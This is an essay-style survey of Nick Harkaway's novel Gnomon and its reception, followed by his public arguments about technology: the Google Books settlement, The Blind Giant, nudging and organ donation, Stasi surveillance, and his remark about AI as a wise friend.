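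Kara.Reviews' *Review of Gnomon* concludes that humans will spoil any attempt to run a direct democracy with AI, but the plot doesn't support so broad a conclusion. The novel tests only a safeguard that the public knows nothing about, not one that voters have openly agreed to, such as a published rule for delaying certain decisions. It also leaves open whether voters would make disastrous choices without Firespine, because that claim comes from the people who built and run the system and who need the claim to be true.

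The final twist makes the evidence even weaker. If Neith exists only in Hunter's head, then she learned everything she knows during a struggle between Hunter and the interrogators, who each want to convince her of something. Even so, a state that has told its citizens the procedure is no worse than a trip to the dentist is still holding a woman and searching her mind for days against her will.

### Writing the book

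In *Regarding Gnomon* (2017), an essay on his website, Harkaway recalls that the novel began as a handful of images that came to him all at once. They included a man in the water facing a huge shark, an alchemist in her study, a woman in an MRI machine and a detective struggling to make sense of it all. He normally works out a story's structure first, but this time he tried writing without a plan, as he had heard William Gibson does. The revisions felt like starting a new book every four months or so.

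He spent much of his first two years on the book describing how Britain might slide into totalitarianism through "liberal good intentions", which he thought was a timely warning. While he was still writing, Britain voted to leave the European Union and America elected Donald Trump. The nationalism he saw in both votes was a cruder danger than the one he had imagined. Something like it appears in Bekele's part of the novel, where racists set fire to the painter's house.

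Harkaway described the rewriting more fully to Eliot Peper (2019) in *An Interview with Nick Harkaway*, published by the Los Angeles Review of Books. Whenever he changed one character's story, he had to change another's to match, then go back and revise the first. Whole versions of Gnomon's second section disappeared, as did a nationalist bomb-maker called Mr Jack, a Visigoth chieftain, a cult of shark-worshippers in future London and a butterfly that dreamed of being one of Bach's children. Some of the hidden references he worked hardest on are still in the text, but he no longer remembers or understands them.

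He told Peper that he had been trying to write something like the work of Jorge Luis Borges, the Argentine writer of short, puzzle-like stories. Borges claimed to be too lazy to write novels, so he wrote appreciations of imaginary ones. Hunter's books belong to the same tradition, since booksellers list them but nobody can find a copy. Lönnrot shares a surname with the detective in Borges's "Death and the Compass", who deciphers a trail of clues that a criminal has laid to trap him. Neith's investigation turns out to be a similar trap.

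On the last page, Gnomon tells readers that by finishing the story they have become Gnomon too. Harkaway half-jokingly described the novel to Peper as an image of his own head that imprints itself on whoever reads it, and so as a kind of immortality. On publication day he was annoyed to realise that the immortality belonged to the man he had been in 2016 and 2017, with whom he was now competing.

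This ambition is odd for a book about why it is wrong to alter people's minds. Bekele suggests an answer when he recalls wanting to make paintings that viewers could appreciate only if they willingly let the work change them. Readers can at least stop reading *Gnomon*, while Hunter has no way to stop the machine.

### Reception

Reviewers admired the book's ambition, but many thought it was too long. Michael Dirda (2018), in *‘Gnomon’ explores the shadows of a surveillance state*, found each of the four lives exciting and compared the final chapters to a roller coaster, but conceded that the book was "probably a bit too long". Sheehan, who had liked the System, thought the book sometimes suffered from its size. Steven Poole of *The Guardian*, who had also tired of *The Gone-Away World*, thought *Gnomon* read like the first draft of a tighter, 400-page novel and was full of unnecessary explanations.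 In the same newspaper, Roberts listed it among the best science fiction of 2017 and called it amazing and unforgettable.

Critics disagreed about whether Harkaway explains too much or too little. Niall Alexander (2018), in *Conceptual Mass*, judged *Gnomon* probably his best novel but complained that he keeps giving away answers that readers would enjoy working out. Darragh McManus, in the *Irish Independent*, praised the female characters, yet by the end could not say who had done what, or whether any of them existed. Both complaints are fair, because Harkaway repeatedly points out the links between the stories but for most of the book withholds the one fact that explains them, that Neith is inside Hunter's mind.

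Reviewers also disagreed about the ending. Kara.Reviews was slightly disappointed that such an intricate book came down to whether the System is a good thing and who should be allowed to adjust it. Tim Martin, in The Spectator Australia's *A dense, angry fable* (2017), thought it was the only possible ending and wanted to applaud. Raven had guessed roughly where the plot was going a third of the way through, and spent the rest of the novel wondering how Harkaway would make it work. He had not expected to be addressed directly at the end, and he called the novel a masterpiece.

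## The Blind Giant and Harkaway's public arguments about technology

By the time *Gnomon* appeared, Harkaway had been arguing about technology outside his novels for eight years. He became known for it in 2009, when he opposed a deal that would have let Google sell millions of scanned library books. He has since defended the internet against people who think it is ruining our minds, and criticised governments that steer their citizens' choices. On the whole he likes new technology, but he distrusts anyone who decides in advance how other people will live with it.

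### The Google Books settlement

Google began scanning library books in 2004 to make their text searchable. It did not ask permission from authors whose books were still in copyright, and in 2005 the Authors Guild, which represents American writers, and a group of publishers both sued. The parties announced a settlement on 28 October 2008. By mid-April 2009, only six law journal articles had mentioned it, according to *The Online Discussion of the Google Book Search Settlement*, a Harvard survey. Most of the debate took place on blogs, including Harkaway's.

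The deal went far beyond search, because it would have let Google sell access to whole books. *Book publishing*, a press report on the website of Russia's Presidential Library, puts the payment to authors at $60 for each title that appeared online, plus a share of the revenue. The lawsuit was a class action, which one party brings on behalf of everyone in the same position, so the settlement would bind even British authors who had never heard of it, unless they opted out. Harkaway opted out, argued against the deal on BBC radio in May 2009, and signed a petition claiming that it "renders copyright essentially meaningless".

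The petition exaggerated, since authors could still opt out. But the deal would have let Google go ahead without asking them first. This mattered most for "orphan" books, whose copyright owners can't be traced and so were never going to opt out. Google would have had a licence to sell these books, and a competitor could have got the same licence only through a lawsuit and settlement of its own.

On 18 September 2009 the US Department of Justice told the court that the parties to the Google Books settlement were in effect making new law, and raised the question of monopoly. A week later, in the Guardian article *Google Books deal forces us to rethink copyright* (2009), Harkaway wrote that he was relieved, because opting out had felt like a huge decision, but also disappointed, because he thought Google's plan for a library "staggering and exciting". He wanted governments to reform copyright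 law instead. Jenna Newman, in the scholarly article *The Google Books Settlement*, likewise saw the deal as a private contract used in place of copyright law that did not exist.

Judge Denny Chin rejected an amended version of the settlement on 22 March 2011. Writer Beware's *Judge Chin Denies Google Book Settlement* (2011) quotes his opinion that a universal digital library would benefit many people but that the deal "would simply go too far". The deal would have given Google rights over entire books without the copyright owners' permission, and an advantage over its competitors. As Catherine Saez reported in *Google, Authors, Will Need To Rethink Digital Book Settlement*, Chin urged the parties to consider making it opt-in.

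They never agreed on such a deal, so the lawsuit went ahead. On 14 November 2013 Chin ruled that scanning books to make them searchable was fair use, meaning American law allows it without permission. Maurizio Borghi and Stavroula Karapapa, writing on Oxford University Press's blog, were not surprised, because American courts had been moving towards that view for some time. An appeal court agreed with Chin in October 2015. In *Second Circuit clears the last hurdle for Google Book Search*, Matthew Sag, a law professor who had filed briefs on Google's side, called the result a great victory for the public interest.

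The settlement failed for reasons close to Harkaway's own, but he got little else he had hoped for. Google did not need to ask authors before scanning their books. It still cannot sell those books whole without permission, so the library that excited him has never opened, and Congress has not passed a law that would allow it.

### The Blind Giant

The publisher John Murray signed Harkaway to write *The Blind Giant* in April 2011, less than a month after Chin rejected the settlement, and published it the following year. Harkaway, who was born the year the video game Pong came out, calls himself a "missing link" between people who grew up before the internet and people who have never lived without it. Penguin Random House uses the phrase to advertise the American ebook.

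*The Blind Giant* opens with two futures. In the first, technology has nearly extinguished abstract thought and people's sense of being separate individuals; the second is a "happy valley". Andrew McMillen (2012), in *New portals of perception in a digital age*, thought them equally convincing. Harkaway argues that the technology itself doesn't determine which one we get. He writes that people must "get involved, or get sidelined": they invented these machines to better their lives, but governments and corporations will decide how to use them if the public doesn't help to decide.

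According to a bioethics website's review of *The Blind Giant* (2013), the book has three parts, which move from information overload and the law, through work, play and crowds, to what being human now involves. Harkaway admits in an opening note that much of the book will probably be out of date before anyone reads it. He therefore tries to connect subjects and raise questions, and he set up a website where readers could argue about each chapter. He also suggests that we are living through "peak digital", a short period in which people enjoy "a fantasy of infinite resources at low market prices", though it has lasted longer than he implied.

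The weakness of Harkaway's advice to get involved is that it does not tell readers what to press for, so hardly anyone would object to it. The StoryGraph reviewer tacanderson found very few firm conclusions in the book and assumed that Harkaway wanted people to reach their own. The Google dispute is some evidence that involvement works, because the judge took authors' objections seriously, though they also had the Department of Justice on their side.

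In the afterword, Harkaway says the book began with "unpicking the idea that digital technology was responsible for all our ills". One of his main opponents was Nicholas Carr. In *The Critical Net Critic*, Rob Lucas singles Carr out among critics of technology for his clarity and historical range. Carr argued in a 2008 magazine article, "Is Google Making Us Stupid?", and a 2010 book, *The Shallows*, that the internet trains people to skim and click until they lose the habit of deep reading. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield gave similar warnings.

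In *The best books on Negotiating the Digital Age*, an interview with Alec Ash that the website Five Books published on 23 May 2012, Harkaway agreed that using the internet changes the brain. But he said that everything we do often changes it, including ping-pong, which builds up the parts that deal with space, timing and tactics. Even if the change were for the worse, he doubted that it would affect everyone at once and leave them unable to change back. He also complained that he had to read six paragraphs of a newspaper article linking Facebook to aggressive narcissism before learning that nobody had shown Facebook to be the cause. He thought it just as likely that society was already narcissistic.

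This is a good reply to anyone who claims that the damage is permanent, but Carr doesn't need to claim that. A reader who checks a phone all day could recover, just as a ping-pong player who stopped practising could by starting again, but may never put the phone down for long enough. Harkaway comes close to conceding this in a passage of the book quoted by Watershed, an arts centre in Bristol. People are "mutable, persuadable and vulnerable to clever distortions", he writes, and being human is "like walking in a high wind: you have to keep paying attention". Carr thinks the internet makes paying attention difficult.

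Critics liked the book, largely for its moderation. The Independent called Harkaway a "qualified optimist" who wants people in charge of machines and recognises that states and corporations may abuse them. McMillen reviewed the book alongside Andrew Keen's *Digital Vertigo*, an attack on social media that he found convoluted and messy. He much preferred Harkaway, finding him measured and thoughtful, but noted that Harkaway leaves the admission about the book's origins until the end. Lloyd Shepherd, in *Monitoring the Changes*, remarked that nearly all books about the internet take rigid positions. Shepherd's magazine, Literary Review, praised this one's warmth and said it had enough aphorisms to supply "PowerPoint presentations in Shoreditch for decades to come". Hachette Australia's *The Blind Giant* prints that line as a compliment.

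Another StoryGraph reader objected to how Harkaway measures engagement on Twitter. He judges it partly by how many accounts people follow, and he admires someone who follows about 15,000. The reader used a knitting site and a book site but disdained Facebook, and she asked whether that made her disengaged. She also asked how anyone could follow 15,000 people and still do anything else.

### No separate digital world

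Harkaway told Ash that he was wary of the phrase "digital world", which appears in his own book's subtitle, because no such world exists. He traced the idea to the mid-1980s, when William Gibson's *Neuromancer*, the film *Tron* and the first graphic interfaces led people to imagine a space behind the screen. When the internet arrived, they mistook it for that space, a free-speaking territory that owed allegiance to "no court and no crown". He argued that people find online what was already in their heads, and that they carry it about with them.

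Many supposedly digital problems are therefore older than computers. Harkaway recommended *The Wealth and Poverty of Nations* by the historian David Landes, who considers the mechanical clock the most significant invention of the past 800 years. People can't sell labour by the hour without a reliable way to measure time. Harkaway thought people who say the internet has changed everything should often look at what happened in 1880 or 1920.

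Harkaway is right that a person harmed online is harmed in the ordinary world, and that its courts have to deal with the harm. *Tigerman*, published two years later, illustrates the point, since the data that nobody may legally keep is on physical ships off the coast. But digital technology does make some old practices much more powerful. For example, researchers had used Twitter to track how people's moods change over the week, and Harkaway himself pointed out that a company could combine such findings with the data Facebook and Google hold about individuals. It might then understand what customers are thinking better than the customers do.

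He was more hopeful about reading the news. Another of his choices was *Tweets from Tahrir*, a collection of messages that people in Cairo's Tahrir Square posted during the Egyptian uprising of 2011. Someone who followed 300 or 400 of them, with the BBC or Al Jazeera on in the background, could piece together an account of events without relying on any one authority. Harkaway called this "synthetic reading rather than subordinate reading". It was also his answer to Carr's complaint about distraction, because a reader who jumps between sources may be putting a story together.

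Like the voting in *Gnomon*, the method depends on people making their mistakes independently. Four hundred eyewitnesses in different parts of a square can correct one another, but not if they are all repeating the same rumour. Readers also need to know that the witnesses are real and were there. In 2012 Twitter showed users posts from accounts they had chosen, in chronological order. It has since let software choose much of what they see, so they may now be building their own version of events from posts they did not select. Anyone following events in the square in English was also hearing mostly from Egyptians who wanted foreigners to listen. Harkaway said that either the BBC or a witness could be wrong, but he did not explain how a reader at home could tell which one was.

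### Nudging and organ donation

Harkaway recommended *Predictably Irrational*, by the behavioural economist Dan Ariely, as a handbook of "behavioural self-defence". He told Ash that governments and companies have become so skilled at influencing decisions that they can push people around like chess pieces. He particularly disliked nudging, which he described as offering people options that are each awful, socially shameful or what the group in power wants them to pick.

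His example was organ donation. Under an opt-in law, only people who have agreed to donate count as donors, and there are never enough organs. He said that counting everyone as willing unless they object would raise the donation rate, which is clearly good for society. But people would then no longer have to think about the question. In his view, deciding is a skill that needs practice, and democracy depends on voters who have it. He said a government that never gives voters a difficult decision is "puppeteering".

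The economist Richard Thaler and the lawyer Cass Sunstein, who popularised nudging in their 2008 book *Nudge*, have a strong reply, which is that some rule has to apply to people who do nothing. An opt-in law also has a default, under which healthy organs go unused. Someone who never gets round to registering gets no more practice at deciding than someone who never gets round to objecting. Nobody can think hard about everything, so a sensible default leaves time for other choices. Thaler and Sunstein also require a nudge to be easy to refuse. Filling in a form to opt out of donation is neither awful nor shameful, so the example does not fit Harkaway's own description.

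Their reply deals with the claim that opt-out laws are especially bad for decision-making. Another option is to ask everybody, for instance when they renew a driving licence, which would give citizens the practice in making decisions that Harkaway wants them to have. Thaler has also favoured asking people over presuming their consent, so the two men disagree less on this example than they appear to.

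Evidence since 2012 mostly undermines Harkaway's concession that changing the default "very simply" produces more donors. In 2024 a team led by Mattea Dallacker, of the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, published a study of five countries that had switched to opt-out, including Chile, Sweden and Wales, and found no resulting increase in donation from the dead. Wales had looked promising because families agreed to donation more often in the first few years after its law changed in December 2015. England followed in May 2020, and the proportion of families who agree has since fallen from roughly two thirds to about 60 per cent, though the pandemic makes the comparison difficult. Spain has had an opt-out law since 1979, but its donation rate climbed only after 1989, when it began putting trained coordinators in hospitals.

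Families are probably a large part of the explanation. In Britain and many other countries, doctors consult them and rarely go ahead against their wishes. When somebody has signed the register, about nine British families in ten agree. Families learn much less from silence under an opt-out law, since it could mean consent, indifference or ignorance of the law. That uncertainty is a better argument for making people decide than the one Harkaway used. He offered Ash no evidence that filling in a single form affects how well people vote, and a choice that most people make only once can't give them much practice at making decisions.

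Harkaway had already encountered an opt-out default in the Google settlement, which also treated silence as agreement. The company that wrote that rule would have made money from authors who failed to notice it. An organ donation law, by contrast, aims to benefit patients, and it applies to citizens who can vote to change it. His worry about puppeteering is most convincing when people cannot see who set the default or cannot remove it, as with the secret steering of votes in *Gnomon*.

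### Inventions and the societies that use them

Harkaway sounded less cheerful in his interview with Peper, which the Los Angeles Review of Books published in February 2019. He still held that technology doesn't determine the future. He called scientific advances "societally plastic" and said the same precise lenses could lead to spy satellites, weather science, endoscopes or microbiology, depending on a society's biases. He thought automation might bring a basic income and something near plenty for all, or a "hypercapitalist wasteland" with no safety net.

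The argument fits the rejuvenation drug in *Titanium Noir*, which does most of its harm because one man controls it. It works less well for inventions designed for a particular purpose. A lens can be used to look at a cell or a city, but a network of cameras that recognises faces is already close to being a surveillance system. Harkaway also said that a society shaped by its earlier technology often won't resist the trend, even when no law of physics prevents it from doing so, though in 2012 he had been confident that people could change back.

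His view of authority had shifted too. He had told Ash with approval that people now had less respect for authoritative statements and assumed they had a right to take part. Seven years later he was frightened by what happens when people can no longer define themselves by family name, birthplace, religion and trade. He told Peper that some seize desperately on a single identity, giving fundamentalism, Trump and Brexit as examples. He said these were ways of protecting the self, not political decisions at all. That may describe some voters, but with this explanation he doesn't have to ask whether others had ordinary political reasons.

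### Surveillance and the East German example

Harkaway told Peper that people who say they have nothing to hide are mistaken, because they don't yet know what they have to hide. It could be an undiagnosed illness, sympathy for trade unions, or a gaming habit that an employer would dislike. His main objection is that surveillance changes how people behave, whether or not it exposes anything. It makes some people more cautious and others more rash, and continued pressure can end in collaboration or revolt.

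One of his examples was a fruit-seller who set himself on fire, presumably Mohamed Bouazizi, the Tunisian street trader whose death in January 2011 helped start the Arab Spring. The example is a poor one, since Bouazizi was protesting against officials who had harassed him and taken his goods. Harkaway's other example was East Germany, where he said the files of the Stasi, the secret police, showed that "basically one-third of the population was spying on the rest", and that many of those people were horrified because they did not remember doing it.

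The figure is far too high. When the regime collapsed in 1989, the Stasi had about 91,000 full-time employees and roughly 170,000 to 190,000 informers, together about one in sixty of the country's some 16 million people. Estimates of everyone who informed at any time in the Stasi's forty years come to several hundred thousand, still far below a third of the population. Harkaway may have been thinking of the people it watched, since a common estimate is that it kept files on about six million, some of them West Germans.

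The forgetting is less far-fetched. The novelist Christa Wolf was briefly a Stasi informer around 1960, and the Stasi later spied on her for decades. When she learned from its files in the 1990s that she had been an informer, she said she had repressed the memory. But former informers have a reason to claim they forgot, and a few such cases cannot show that forgetting was common.

Harkaway's general argument still holds after the correction, which may even strengthen it. One informer among sixty people is enough to make the other fifty-nine careful if they can't tell who it is. The economists Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch compared East German counties and found that, years after reunification, people trusted one another less where the Stasi had used more informers. But the correction undermines Harkaway's account of collaboration. If surveillance turned ordinary people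 into spies on their neighbours as readily as he suggests, far more than one in sixty would have informed.

### A perfect, wise friend

Harkaway made his best-known remark about AI in the 2019 interview, as an aside while explaining how much he likes rocket ships. He said people are trying to build AI because they want "a perfect, wise friend" who will stop them doing stupid things, not so that it can make coffee and walk the dog. He compared this friend to the angels "we were promised who never show up".

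This doesn't fully explain why companies build AI, because it leaves out money and the wish to have work done without paying people. It is a better guess about what users want. Harkaway made it more than three years before ChatGPT was released, and many people now ask chatbots about their health, work and marriages.

The wish is hard to reconcile with what he had said about nudging. A friend who always knew best would give people as little practice in deciding as any default does, and less reason to resist. Whether the two views conflict depends largely on what "stop" means. A friend can argue with someone who is about to make a mistake and then let them make it. The people who secretly steer Britain in *Gnomon* also believe they are saving citizens from stupidity, but they do not let them refuse. Harkaway described a longing and did not tell Peper whether anybody should satisfy it.

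In 2023, Harkaway predicted that AI would speed up the search for new drugs. He was also one of twelve writers, including Evaristo and Winterson, who contributed to *‘It is a beast that needs to be tamed’*, a Guardian feature on AI published on 11 November that year.
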